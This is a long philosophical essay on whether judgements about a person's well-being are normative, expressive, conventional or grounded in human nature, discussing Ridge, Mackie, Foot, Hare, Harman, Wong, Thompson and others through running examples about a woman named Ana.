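Fletcher and Brown both treat "this would be good for me" and "I prudentially ought to do this" as normative. Ridge (2024), in *Normativity, prudence and welfare*, argues that only the second is normative in the full sense. Judging only that eating less fat would be good for me doesn't settle what to do, but judging that I prudentially ought to eat less fat does, unless some other kind of reason outweighs it.

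Ridge supports this with a new use of Moore's open question. Someone might know that an investment would be best for her own welfare, but think that the money would help strangers more and that her welfare gives her no more reason to act than theirs does. Someone else might know the same thing but think that there is no reason to do anything. Neither seems confused about what "welfare" means. But someone who said "I prudentially ought to invest, though there are no reasons to do anything" would be contradicting herself. Ridge compares welfare to promising, since a person who thinks that promises never give anyone a reason can still tell when somebody has made one.

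Ridge's most elaborate example comes from Derek Parfit. A man has six months to live, and his life will be barely worth living. Surgeons could instead divide his brain at once and put each half into a healthy body. Parfit argued that neither resulting person would be the man, but that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which the man would have with both. If the man agreed, he could judge that refusing the operation would be better for *him*, since he would live six more months, and yet see no reason to refuse. Ridge's second argument requires only that Parfit's theory make sense, though many readers will doubt that it is true.

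Ridge thinks the concept of welfare has a conditional connection with reasons. If there are any prudential reasons, a person has one to do what would increase her welfare. Someone can accept this without believing that there are prudential reasons, just as an atheist can accept that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. This explains why arguments about welfare look like arguments about value. The hedonist and the Aristotelian disagree about what a prudent person would care about if prudence gives us reasons at all.

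Ridge's view handles one case better than Brown's. A nihilist, who accepts no norms about what to do or want, can say that torture is bad for its victims. On Brown's account, saying this would mean accepting a norm about what to want for them. Brown could answer that the nihilist is only reporting norms that other people accept, but that is a strange reading when the nihilist is himself the victim. Yet Ridge doesn't show that judgements of well-being are purely descriptive. To decide between the hedonist and the Aristotelian, we still have to ask what prudence would require, and an expressivist can say that any answer expresses an attitude.

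### If all such judgements were false

J. L. Mackie agreed with the expressivists that there are no moral facts, but in *Ethics* (1977) he argued that people who make moral judgements are trying to state facts and always fail. This position is called error theory. Mackie thought that moral facts would have to give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted, and he found such facts too "queer" to believe in. He also cited the differences between societies' moral codes as evidence. If error theory covered well-being, a doctor who said that an untreated burn was bad for her patient would be mistaken.

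Fletcher (2018), in *Pain for the moral error theory?*, turns this consequence into an argument against Mackie.

1. If the arguments for error theory succeed against morality, similar arguments succeed against well-being.
2. But some things are good or bad for people.
3. So the arguments don't succeed against morality.

The second premise is very hard to deny, because denying it means saying that no pain has ever been bad for the person who felt it. Philosophers call this kind of reply a "companions in guilt" argument. It may stop a particular attack on morality but, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* notes, it offers no constructive defence.

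An error theorist can resist the first premise by saying that "bad for her" refers to something ordinary, such as pain, and that "wrong" doesn't. Fletcher answers by imagining two societies. In one, people want contemplation for themselves and their children, envy those who have more time for it, and tell their friends to have fun only if it helps them contemplate. In the other, people treat pleasure the same way. The two societies seem to disagree about what is good for people, which they couldn't do if each used "good for" to name a different natural property. Fletcher grants that this isn't decisive, because a desire theorist could say that both societies are talking about desire satisfaction and have false theories of it, as people once had false theories of water.

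Ridge's distinction gives the error theorist another way to resist the argument. She can deny that anyone prudentially ought to do anything and still agree that agony makes a life go worse. The first premise is then plausible only for the prudential "ought", and the second is undeniable only for well-being. If this is right, someone can be as sceptical as Mackie about moral obligation and still believe that some lives go better than others. Otherwise, Mackie's arguments imply that burns aren't bad for people, and it would be more sensible to doubt his arguments than to accept that conclusion.

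### An inference about Ana

Expressivists also have to explain ordinary reasoning.

1. If loneliness is bad for Ana, then losing her neighbour is bad for her.
2. Loneliness is bad for Ana.
3. So losing her neighbour is bad for her.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. In the 1960s the British philosopher Peter Geach used inferences of this form against expressivists, and he credited the underlying point to the German logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who asserts line 2 expresses an attitude against loneliness, but a hermit who thinks loneliness harmless could assert line 1 without having that attitude. If the words "loneliness is bad for Ana" get their meaning from the attitude they express, they seem to mean different things in the two lines. The inference would then be invalid, like "Banks employ cashiers; the river has a bank; so the river employs cashiers." But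 it is plainly valid, and a realist can easily explain why. The words describe the same state of affairs in both lines, though only someone who asserts line 2 claims that it obtains.

Blackburn answered in 1984 that line 1 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of being against loneliness for Ana while not minding the loss of Ana's neighbour. A speaker who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 has the combination she disapproves of. Critics replied that this is a failing but not a contradiction, just as a smoker who disapproves of smoking hasn't made a mistake in logic.

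Gibbard's answer is closer to how logicians treat ordinary statements. He treats each judgement as ruling out certain combinations of facts and norms. If we leave the facts aside, there are four combinations of norms someone might accept about what to want for Ana out of care.

| Want Ana not to be lonely? | Want her not to lose her neighbour? | Which line rules this out? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
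| Yes | No | Line 1 |
| No | Yes | Line 2 |
| No | No | Line 2 |

Only the first row is left, and in that row line 3 holds. The word "if" now works as it does elsewhere.

Expressivists still have to explain negation. Ben might think that loneliness is bad for Ana, think that it *isn't* bad for her, or have no view. An expressivist must find an attitude for the second case that is more than the absence of the first, and explain why having both would be inconsistent. Gibbard assumes that accepting and rejecting the same norm is inconsistent, and his critics want this explained. In *Being For* (2008), Mark Schroeder suggested that every such judgement could express one attitude, which he called being for something. Ben would be for wanting Ana to avoid loneliness if he thought it bad for her, and for *not* wanting this if he thought it wasn't. These attitudes are inconsistent in the way that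 believing something and believing its negation are. But Schroeder thought that this solution couldn't be extended to tenses or to words like "most", and he concluded that expressivism is coherent but false.

A biographer who writes that most of Ana's years went badly for her uses both the past tense and "most". Expressivists are still working on the problem, so it would be premature to call it a refutation. But they need a complicated theory of language to explain an inference that a realist can explain in one sentence. If Ridge is right that the sentences about Ana are largely descriptive, much of the problem disappears for well-being, though it remains for "ought".

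### Good knives and injured hands

Geach had made a different argument against this view in "Good and Evil" (1956). We can split "this is a red car" into "this is red" and "this is a car", but we can't split "this is a big flea" in the same way, because even a big flea is a small animal. Geach argued that "good" works like "big". Calling someone a good burglar doesn't mean that he is good and that he is a burglar. The noun supplies the standard, so we have to know the noun to know what "good" requires. Somebody who knows what knives are for can tell that one is good without wanting a knife or approving of cutting. Geach thought that "good human being" works in the same way.

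Hare replied in 1957 that Geach's argument succeeds only for words like "knife". Being for cutting is part of what "knife" means, but we can understand "human being" without knowing what human beings are for, or whether they are for anything. People who call someone a good human being therefore have to supply the standard themselves. Hare seems right about this. Geach's point about grammar shows that "good" needs a standard, but not where the standard for a human life comes from. His point also concerns being good *of* a kind, and it was hard for Aristotle to infer from that, in his function argument, what is good *for* a member of the kind.

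Foot argued in "Moral Beliefs" (1958–59) that attitudes themselves can't be directed at just anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* entry gives her example of pride. It makes no sense for a man to be proud of laying one hand over the other three times in an hour, unless, say, he is recovering from a stroke. Pride requires some achievement or advantage, so "even feelings are logically vulnerable to facts". Similarly, Foot argued that a man who thinks it a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour may praise people for doing so, but can't be judging it good without some special background.

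She then argued that a speaker can't call just anything an injury. An injury to a hand or an eye is damage that stops it from doing its work, and people have reason to avoid this because they need their hands and eyes for almost anything they might want to do. So the condition of Ana's hand and what people use hands for can establish that she has been harmed, whatever the speaker feels about it.

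Foot argues similarly about the word "rude". Behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who agrees that a remark did this but denies that it was rude can't tell us what *would* be rude. He can refuse to talk about rudeness, but if he uses the word he must accept what counts as evidence for it. In a footnote, Fletcher suggests that the same is true of well-being. His example, also from Foot, is that nobody could coherently think the only thing good for people is looking at hedgehogs by moonlight.

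Much of Foot's disagreement with Hare depends on what counts as harm. Hare held that a person's moral principles are whatever universal principles they act on. In *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, Foot answered that never treading on the lines between paving stones wouldn't be a moral principle, even if someone always did it and expected it of others. She held that moral principles have to concern human good and harm. If harm were whatever a speaker condemned, this restriction would exclude nothing.

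Hare replied in "Descriptivism" (1963). He agreed that we would be baffled by a man who valued hand-clasping for its own sake, but he attributed this to what human beings happen to want, not to a rule about the word "good". He also thought that words like "rude" combine a description with a condemnation, and that we can separate the two. A speaker could say that Ana has lost the use of her hand and leave open whether this is bad for her.

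Someone can leave it open, and a conscript may even be glad of a wound that sends him home. But Foot can say that the wound is still a harm, which he accepts for the sake of a greater good. Her explanation of why injuries are bad, though, appeals to what people are likely to want, so a desire theorist can accept it. At most, she shows that whoever judges Ana's life doesn't get to decide what harms her. Her argument doesn't settle whether something could harm Ana regardless of what she herself wants.

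An expressivist who follows Brown can accept part of Foot's point. A father who wants his daughter to see hedgehogs by moonlight, and doesn't mind that she is hungry, ill and frightened, doesn't seem to care about her. If judgements of well-being express norms for caring, then limits on what counts as care are also limits on what anyone can think good for a person. But Brown describes care in terms of how things seem to the carer, who feels fear when his daughter is in what he regards as danger. A father who panicked when clouds hid the moon might therefore count as caring. To exclude him, Brown could insist that care includes the response to distress that children show from their second year. Facts about human psychology would then restrict what anyone could think good for a person, which would bring Brown's view somewhat closer to Foot's.

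### What an expressivist can take from Aristotle

An expressivist can agree with Aristotle about which lives go well. She can say that Ana's forty contented years in front of the television were largely wasted, that slavery harmed even contented slaves, and that the majority is wrong about pleasure. She can also cite facts about human capacities as her reasons. Nussbaum's early, openly evaluative account of human nature fits her view better than Aristotle's does.

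But the expressivist can't accept Aristotle's view of what makes these judgements true. He thinks that human nature sets the standard for a human life, much as the nature of an eye makes sight good for it. On his view, someone who knew all the facts about human beings and still denied that friendship was good for them would have failed to understand what a human being is. The expressivist thinks that such a person might fully understand human beings and just reject a norm that she accepts. Foot later tried to defend Aristotle's view by comparing goodness in human beings with goodness in plants and animals.

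Aristotelians and expressivists also explain people's opinions about well-being differently. Parents almost everywhere want their children to have friends, and an Aristotelian can say this is because they have noticed that friendship is good for children. An expressivist can say the same, but she explains the parents' agreement by their similar needs and sympathies, which lead them to accept similar norms. The Aristotelian's explanation is hard to reject for opinions about broken bones and hunger, because a child with a broken leg is worse off before anyone has formed an attitude to it. The expressivist's explanation is at least as good for Aristotle's claim that contemplation is the best human activity, since most of the people who have ranked contemplation first were philosophers, who had their own reasons to admire it.

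## The view that standards of a good life are conventions

Conventionalists think that whole societies, like philosophers, rank their own way of life first, and that there is no standard of a good life apart from the ones societies have adopted. Like Aristotle, they think a judgement about someone's life can be true or false, but they think a society's agreements and practices determine which it is. Most of them wrote about morality, and their arguments don't always apply to well-being.

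### Unmarried at forty

Suppose Ana is forty, has never married, and lives in a farming valley where people think a single woman has missed the main thing in life. In a port thirty miles away, people think some women do better married and others single. Someone might make any of three claims about this.

1. The valley and the port have different standards of a good life.
2. Staying single is bad for Ana relative to the valley's standard and harmless relative to the port's, and there is no further fact about whether it is bad for her.
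3. Some goods exist only because people share a practice. Nobody can be a wife where there is no such thing as marriage.

The first claim doesn't entail the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) entry calls the moral versions of these claims descriptive and metaethical relativism, and reports that philosophers generally agree that the first doesn't entail the second. People in the valley may be wrong, as they could be about whether a well is safe to drink from. Or people in the two places may share a standard and disagree about the facts, for instance if those in the valley believe that single women die young. Even a dispute that nobody could settle might show only that we can't know the answer, or that the expressivists are right.

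The third claim is compatible with objectivity. Checkmate depends on the rules of chess, but whether a player has checkmated her opponent is still a matter of fact, and the rules don't determine whether winning is good for her. Similarly, the valley's customs determine who counts as married, but that doesn't settle whether marriage is good for the people in it. Aristotle could accept this, since citizenship and public honours also depend on shared practices.

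Customs also affect what happens to people. If nobody in the valley invites single women to dinner, Ana will be lonely, and staying single will be bad for her there. A visitor from the port could agree, because he also thinks loneliness is bad. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman gives a similar example. Jack should drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both may be following the same principle of driving on the side that law and custom require. Harman, himself a relativist, says this isn't yet relativism. Assessing the second claim therefore requires the test for stance-independence, in which Ana's circumstances, including how her neighbours treat her, stay the same and only the judges change.

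### Custom and nature in Greece

The Greeks of the fifth century BC contrasted *nomos* (custom or law) with *physis* (nature). Herodotus, in his *Histories* (1920 translation), tells how Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They said no price would. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, what would make them burn the bodies as Greeks did, and they cried out in horror. Herodotus thought that any nation, after examining all the customs in the world, would choose its own. He agreed with the poet Pindar that custom is "lord of all".

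The story illustrates the first claim but gives little support to the second. The Greeks and the Callatiae both want to honour their fathers, but disagree about which act would do so. Since an act honours someone only where people understand it that way, much of their disagreement falls under the third claim. Herodotus's remark that every nation would choose its own customs is more troubling for an objectivist because, if he is right, a nation's confidence in its customs is poor evidence that they are good.

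In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates takes the sophist Protagoras to hold that whatever a city considers just is just for that city, for as long as the city thinks so. But Socrates adds that Protagoras would not dare to say the same about what benefits a city, because a city can pass a law expecting to gain from it and be mistaken. Antiphon, another sophist, wrote that someone who breaks the law unseen escapes disgrace and punishment, but someone who goes against nature suffers just as much when nobody is watching. So these early defenders of the view that justice is conventional seem to have thought that benefit and harm were not.

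### Trances and kindness

Anthropologists revived the argument in the twentieth century. In *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict collected cases in which people whom her own society would have called abnormal lived successfully elsewhere. Among the Shasta of California, a woman who fell rigid to the ground and heard a spirit's song could become a healer and counsellor with more prestige than anyone else in the community. Many American Indian tribes had a recognised place for men who took up women's dress and work and sometimes married other men. Benedict thought the troubles of homosexuals in her own society were "local and cultural" and came from the conflicts it forced on them. She concluded that modern civilisation has no "monopoly of social good or of social sanity".

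This is evidence about well-being as well as morality, and strong evidence that the same temperament can lead to a good life in one place and a miserable one in another. But it doesn't support the second claim. Benedict counts people as doing well if they function "at ease and with honor", and she applies the same measure to California, Siberia and New York. If the measure changed with the society, she could report how each society judged its homosexuals, but she couldn't say that some societies had made their lives harder.

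Her most striking case is Dobu, a Melanesian island studied by the anthropologist Reo Fortune. Fortune described people who took a neighbour's good harvest as proof of theft by magic, never left a cooking pot unguarded for fear of poison, and came close to starving for some months before each harvest. One cheerful man liked to help others, and everyone thought he was crazy. By the island's standard his life was a failure, and a conventionalist who accepts the second claim has to accept that judgment. The other islanders are a greater difficulty for this view, because they met their society's standard, yet it is hard to believe that a life of fear and hunger was as good for them as a life with food and trusted friends would have been. Fortune's account may have been too dark, since anthropologists can bring their own preconceptions to what they see, but the objection applies to any society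 that fits his description.

### Harman's bargain

Harman thought that moral demands arise from implicit agreements, in which people intend to act in certain ways on the understanding that others will too. In 1975 he used this idea to explain why most people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose from a rule requiring as much help as the poor might want, so people settled on a strong rule against harm and a weaker one about help.

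Bargaining may be a good explanation of a moral rule, but it can't explain well-being as a whole. People bargain because they already have interests that an agreement could serve or damage. If being poor or injured were bad for someone only because of an agreement, nobody would have had anything to bargain about.

Harman also argued that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect. He accepted that some professional criminals are therefore not subject to the demand not to kill. If standards of well-being had a similar condition, the valley's standard would apply to Ana only if she accepted it or would accept it if she were informed and rational. Her society would then have no authority over whether it applied to her. This is close to Railton's theory, in which a person's good depends on her own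 informed attitudes.

Another part of Harman's account, his comparison of "wrong" to "tall", is easier to apply to well-being. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. A conventionalist can say that Ana's life is likewise poor by the valley's standard and good by the port's, and that there is nothing more to know. But unlike George, who rarely has to act on either comparison, Ana may have to decide whether to accept a proposal of marriage. She then needs to know which standard to use, and she can't learn that from the comparison with height.

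### Mackie on ways of life

Mackie supported his error theory with an argument about the best explanation of moral disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he began with how much moral views vary and how hard moral disputes are to settle. He thought the better explanation was that moral judgements "reflect adherence to and participation in different ways of life", rather than that there are objective moral facts which some cultures are much worse placed to discover than others. On his account, people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. A conventionalist accepts this explanation but, unlike Mackie, says the judgements are true relative to the ways of life that produced them.

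The explanation is plausible for Ana's neighbours. The valley's farms needed large families, so most women married, and people came to see a single woman as a failure. If the people of the port had farmed the valley instead, they would probably see her that way too.

An objectivist can answer that the valley's conditions affected the facts as well as the opinions. Where women earned no wages, marriage may have been their only route to security and company. If so, the neighbours' grandparents were right about the women they knew. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, mentions a relativist reply to such arguments, that different conditions can't explain disputes about eating animals, the status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for a hundred others. But those disputes concern how to treat others. Comparable disputes about well-being would be between people who value independence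 and people who value family duty, or between admirers of honour and admirers of comfort, where both sides know the same facts about how each life goes. Mackie's explanation of such disputes looks at least as good as the objectivist's. It is less good for the belief that hunger is bad for people, which doesn't seem to depend on any particular way of life.

### Wong's limits

The American philosopher David Wong has tried to account for both kinds of case. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he defends "pluralistic relativism", the view that there are several true moralities but that human nature and circumstances limit which moralities can be true.

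1. Morality has functions. It promotes cooperation, and it helps individuals to flourish.
2. People have physical and social needs, a need for knowledge, and a good deal of self-interest. Any morality that is to work must therefore include some norm of returning good for good, since it can't rely on pure altruism.
3. People also need to be able to set priorities and act on them, which they learn from those who bring them up. An adequate morality must therefore support families or other close relationships.
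4. These limits exclude many moralities but leave more than one. The norms that a group accepts then settle what is true for its members.

Wong often contrasts moralities centred on family and community with moralities centred on individual rights. The two may include the same values but rank them differently. He thinks this explains why someone can disagree with another person, see that the other is reasonable, and lose confidence that her own view is the only right one. Christopher Gowans, reviewing Wong's *Natural Moralities* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, doubts that many people lose confidence in this way, but he doesn't think Wong's view depends on it. The main point is that facts about human beings restrict which moralities can be right without determining a single one. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong calls the result a "bounded plurality".

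Wong can't be a conventionalist about all of well-being. If a morality can fail because people who live by it don't flourish, that morality doesn't determine what flourishing is. David Copp reached a similar position in 1995 by asking which moral code a society would be rational to choose, given its needs and its other values. He thinks any justified code would promote survival, self-respect and friendship, because people need these to act rationally at all. On his view, friendship would be good for Ana in both the valley and the port. Convention determines only how to rank the goods that people share and what forms those goods take.

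### What could have been different

To find out how much is left to convention, we can ask which customs could have been different and served people equally well. Couples could wear their wedding rings on the opposite hand, and brides could wear red instead of white, without anyone being worse off. It is harder to say whether parents or the couple should choose the match. Either arrangement might work about as well if the couple can refuse, though a woman who wants to choose for herself will do better where she is allowed to. Somebody has to bring up the children, but societies can divide that work in many ways.

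Some societies have required a widow to kill herself. A conventionalist can point out that she gains real honour by it, because the practice makes the act honourable. But her society could have honoured widows for raising their children or advising the young instead, and they would have had both the honour and their lives. The more a good depends on convention, the easier it is to ask why people didn't attach it to something less harmful.

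Wong can ask this question because his idea of human needs doesn't depend on the custom. A conventionalist who thinks a society's standard fully determines well-being can't ask it in the same sense, since by that standard the widow's death may have served her perfectly well.

### Reformers and divided societies

Suppose Ana's niece Clara tells people in the valley that single women can live as well as anyone. On a crude conventionalist view, she is wrong because most of them disagree with her, and she will become right once she persuades enough of them.

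A more careful conventionalist distinguishes a society's basic standards from its opinions about particular cases. The valley admires women who are useful, bring up children and care for the old. Ana runs the school and looks after her father, so Clara can argue that Ana is doing well by the valley's own standards and that her neighbours have misapplied them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar defence of relativism, using the example of American slavery, whose opponents could appeal partly to values their fellow citizens already held.

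This doesn't help a reformer who rejects the basic standards. The conventionalist can say that she is proposing a new convention, so her claim shouldn't be judged false as a description of the old one. That seems reasonable for some reformers. But Clara presumably thinks that women would be better off under the new convention, and neither the old standard nor the new one can settle that impartially. Wong could refer to needs that the old standard neglected. Without something like this, a conventionalist can't say that people in the valley learned anything when they changed their minds.

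Most societies also lack a single view of the good life. People disagree with their neighbours, borrow ideas from foreigners and belong to several groups at once. Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the largely individualistic United States, whose values are correct by the standards of one of their groups but not the other. Ana might belong to a church that honours unmarried women. The conventionalist can answer, as with tallness, that her life goes well by the church's standard and badly by the valley's. This is consistent, and many people with divided loyalties might describe their own lives this way. But if the conventionalist says Ana should be guided by the standard she identifies with most, then her own attitude determines which standard should guide her, and the view has become a kind of subjectivism.

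Gowans warns that Wong's theory of morality could lead in this direction. Wong resists this by arguing that groups must make most of the choices that human nature leaves open, since people couldn't cooperate if everyone chose separately. This is a good argument about promises and property, where neighbours need the same rules, but it is much weaker for well-being, because two women can live next door to each other with different ideas of what makes their own lives good. Wong's reasoning therefore gives Ana's society little claim to decide what makes her life good where needs leave that open.

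### What an Aristotelian has to defeat

An Aristotelian can accept that societies differ and that marriage and honour depend on shared practices. She can also accept that very different lives are equally good, just as several diets are equally healthy, because one objective standard may be met in more than one way. She must reject the claim that a society's approval is enough to make a life good, but the hunger and fear in Fortune's account are already a strong reason to reject it.

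Wong's position, extended to well-being, is a more serious threat to her view. Someone who held it would agree with her about hunger, fear and the widow's death, and deny only that human nature ranks the lives that meet everyone's needs. Aristotle ranked lives of study and public service above contented comfort. To defend that ranking, an Aristotelian has to find something in human nature that favours the more active life even when both lives meet every need on Wong's list.

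## Can facts about human nature show what is good for people?

Philippa Foot looked for a standard in the way people judge plants and animals. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, a conversation with Voorhoeve (2009), she traced the project to 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford. She thought that if a moral judgement only expressed an attitude, she could tell a Nazi that he was wrong, but her words would have no substance. She worked out an alternative over more than fifty years and published it as *Natural Goodness* in 2001. She argued that we call a person's will good or defective in the same sense as an owl's eyes, and that the standard in each case comes from how the species lives.

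Her book is mainly about morality. But if facts about our species can show that cruelty is a defect in a person, they might also show that friendship is good for Ana, or that forty years of television are bad for her.

### How the wolf lives

Foot built on the work of her former student Michael Thompson. In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson (1995) argues that sentences like "The wolf hunts in packs", which are common in nature programmes, describe a form of life rather than give statistics about the animals that share it. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed. Similarly, it is true that human beings have 32 teeth, though few people have all of them.

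Thompson also points out that statements about "the bobcat" combine logically in a way that statistics don't. If the bobcat has four legs and the bobcat breeds in spring, then the bobcat has four legs and breeds in spring. In a town where 60 per cent of people own a car and 60 per cent own a dog, most people own a car and most own a dog, but as few as 20 per cent may own both. Someone who keeps combining true statements about the bobcat will describe an animal more perfect than any real one, and the description will still be true of "the bobcat".

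Thompson denies that general statements about a species are just short for claims about what happens in normal conditions. When we say water is a liquid, he argues, the normal conditions are the temperatures that suit us. But if bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, that is itself a fact about bobcats.

Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, shows how such facts supply a standard for judging an individual. A diver on a distant reef finds a tiny jellyfish with short tentacles and too many mouths, and takes it for a badly deformed member of a species she knows. Then she finds that the reef is full of them and realises that they are a new species, which she calls the umbrella jelly, and that her first specimen was sound apart from a few broken tentacles. She now judges the same animal by the right standard. Thompson's rule is that if the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and a particular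 one has 143, that one is defective in that respect.

Thompson doesn't think the rule adds a value to a neutral fact. An amoeba reproduces by dividing in two, but when a cell divides in a human being, the person only grows or heals. A biologist has to know how the species lives to tell which of these is happening, and that same knowledge is enough for her to tell that something has gone wrong. If Thompson is right, Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is easy to cross for jellyfish, because a jellyfish can be defective whatever anyone feels about it. This leaves open whether the defective jellyfish is any worse off.

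### From wolves to promises

Thompson's rule counts too many things as defects. *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (Millum 2006) gives the example of the heart, which makes a thumping sound, though a silent heart that pumped well wouldn't be defective. Foot avoids this problem by counting only features that play a part in the creature's life. A peacock, for example, needs his coloured tail to attract a mate. But the small blue patch on the tails of the blue tits in Foot's garden did nothing for them, as far as she knew, so she thought a blue tit without one would be rare but not defective.

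Her full derivation has four steps.

1. Members of a species have a life cycle. In plants and animals it consists roughly of growing, staying alive and reproducing.
2. Each species does these things in its own way. Wolves, for example, get food by hunting together.
3. This gives norms for members of the species. A wolf should be able and inclined to hunt with others.
4. We apply the norms to an individual. A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective.

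Human beings can't get what they need without relying on one another, and they do this partly by making promises. Foot concludes that someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect of the will. Keeping a promise will sometimes leave a person much worse off, but she thinks this doesn't count against promise-keeping, just as it doesn't count against swiftness that a swift deer may be the first to run into a trap.

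Foot also thinks that people need much more than survival and offspring. In her view, choosing to have no children doesn't make a woman defective, because the human good differs from the good of an animal. She says that people who couldn't follow a story, join in a song or laugh at a joke would be deprived, even if they survived and reproduced. This claim about well-being is plausible, but she didn't get it from the life cycle in step 1, which is the same for people who laugh at jokes and people who don't.

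The New Zealand philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse set out the extension to human beings more systematically in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). We judge a plant by whether its parts and reactions serve two ends, its own survival and that of its species. For animals that can feel, she adds a third end, freedom from pain and the enjoyment characteristic of the species. For social animals, she adds a fourth, the good functioning of the group. A good wolf is well equipped to serve all four ends in the way that wolves do. Hursthouse argues that the virtues equip a good human being to serve the same four ends. Courage, for instance, helps people protect their children and neighbours.

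Human beings, however, have no single way of getting food or bringing up children. Hursthouse says that we characteristically act rationally, by which she means in ways that we can *rightly* see we have reason to act. The four ends limit what could count as right, so she can't defend just any way of acting. But "rightly" is already an evaluative word, and it has no counterpart in the account of wolves.

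Hursthouse's third end concerns pain and enjoyment, which matter to the creature that feels them, so her scheme comes closer to describing well-being than Foot's wolf example does. But the scheme gives a mixed assessment of Ana's forty years in front of the television. She has survived and enjoyed herself, and Foot at least would excuse her from having children, but she has done little for the group. Her neighbours are worse off for that, but the scheme doesn't show that Ana is.

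### A good bee and a dead one

A worker bee without a sting is defective, but a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. So a trait that makes a bee a good specimen can also kill it. Foot likewise distinguished what is useful from what makes an animal a good specimen. She told Voorhoeve that it might be useful for a predator in a zoo to lack fierceness, but that the lack might still be a defect. Foot's defenders, like Aristotle's before them, have to argue that living excellently is good for the person who does it.

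Evolution makes it harder to infer what is good for a creature from facts about its nature. Natural selection favours features that help a creature leave more descendants, even if they harm the creature itself. While mating, the male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs. If she eats him, they mate for longer and he fathers more of her eggs. A biologist can say that the somersault has a function, but hardly anyone would say that it is good for the spider.

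Foot and Thompson reply that they aren't talking about evolution. To call a feature an adaptation is to make a claim about the species' past, whereas they are describing how its members live now. Millum thinks this leaves them with no way to find out what a feature is for. Many male crickets give the female a parcel of food when they mate, and biologists disagreed about whether it fed the offspring or prolonged the mating. After tracing the history of the gift and experimenting with the parcel's size, they concluded that in most species it prolonged the mating. Millum therefore prefers the American philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, on which a thing's function is, roughly, whatever its ancestors did that explains why it exists. Millum's objection to Foot seems too strong, since anybody can discover that a heart pumps blood without knowing its history. But the cricket case shows that observing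 how a species lives won't always settle what belongs in a description of its life.

Millum then applies the evolutionary account to honesty. Deer with longer legs and less fat would be faster but would starve sooner, so selection favours a moderate speed. He expects it to favour a moderate degree of virtue too. People who never keep promises will find that nobody cooperates with them, and people who always keep them will be easy to exploit. People will therefore leave the most descendants if they keep their word to friends and business partners and break it to strangers they won't meet again. On this account the well-functioning human being is somewhere between virtuous and vicious, and we might have to criticise a person for being kind to strangers. Millum finds this absurd and concludes that "healthy" and "morally good" don't mean the same sort of thing.

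Even Foot's example of the wolf may support his view. The biologist Daniel MacNulty and his colleagues watched wolves hunting elk in Yellowstone National Park, and suggested that in groups of more than about four, some wolves hold back and come along mainly to be present at the kill. Other wolf researchers doubt this explanation. But if it is correct, the wolf that Foot considered defective may be living as wolves in large packs do.

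### Essences and powers

In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka asks which properties make up human nature, rather than what a feature does for the life cycle. He holds that the best life develops these properties to a high degree. He rules out using all the properties that only humans have because, as Williams objected to Aristotle, these include making fires. He also rules out using all the properties that humans couldn't exist without, because these include occupying space, and occupying more space doesn't improve anyone's life. Hurka settles on properties that are essential to human beings and that only living things could have. He thinks these are a certain kind of body and the capacity for theoretical and practical reasoning.

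Descent from other human beings seems to meet this definition too, and nobody can be better or worse at it. Hurka can restrict his account to properties that people can develop. But each restriction strengthens the suspicion that he is choosing a definition to fit goods he already believes in, and he openly rejects definitions that give trivial results. He also claims only that developing one's nature is good, not that it is good *for* anyone, which is consistent with his doubts about the idea of "good for".

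David Hull, an American philosopher of biology, attacked the idea of a human essence in a 1986 paper. Biologists now treat a species as a lineage, like a very large family, and a creature belongs to it by descent rather than by having certain properties. A child who will never learn to speak or reason is therefore as human as anyone else. Even if every living person shared some trait, this would be an accident of the present, since species vary and keep changing.

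Hull's argument is a serious problem for Hurka, but less of one for Thompson, who never claimed that every member of a species has the features in its description. But Thompson still has to say which variants belong in the description. His example of the umbrella jelly avoids this difficulty because he invented the species, but human beings do vary. Roughly a third of the world's adults can digest milk easily. It seems wrong to say either that the adult human being digests milk or that it does not, and it would be silly to call either group defective.

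In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), Richard Kraut argues that living things flourish by developing and exercising their powers. His theory doesn't depend on humans having an essence. A plant flourishes by growing and flowering. People flourish by developing their physical, sensory, emotional, social and intellectual powers and enjoying their use, as a small child does when learning to walk, talk and make friends. Unlike Hurka, Kraut is explicitly writing about what is good for someone, and because his theory requires enjoyment, it can also explain why the bored mathematician gains so little from her theorems.

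Kraut's theory would give Ana a reason to turn off the television, because she has left most of her powers unused. But children also become able to bully, deceive and hold grudges, and some of them enjoy it. If these powers don't count, we need to know why. Kraut can reasonably appeal to our settled beliefs about what is good for children, but then he is using those beliefs to decide which powers count.

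### Why should a wolf hunt?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that an account of human nature is unlikely to favour one kind of ethical life over others unless it is already an ethical theory. People's varied powers and instincts evolved without a plan and don't obviously fit into one harmonious life. A monk, a soldier and a mother of six each develop some human capacities and neglect others. Schwartz (2017) argues that human beings are in no position to construct a complete enough account of their own nature to base moral judgements on it.

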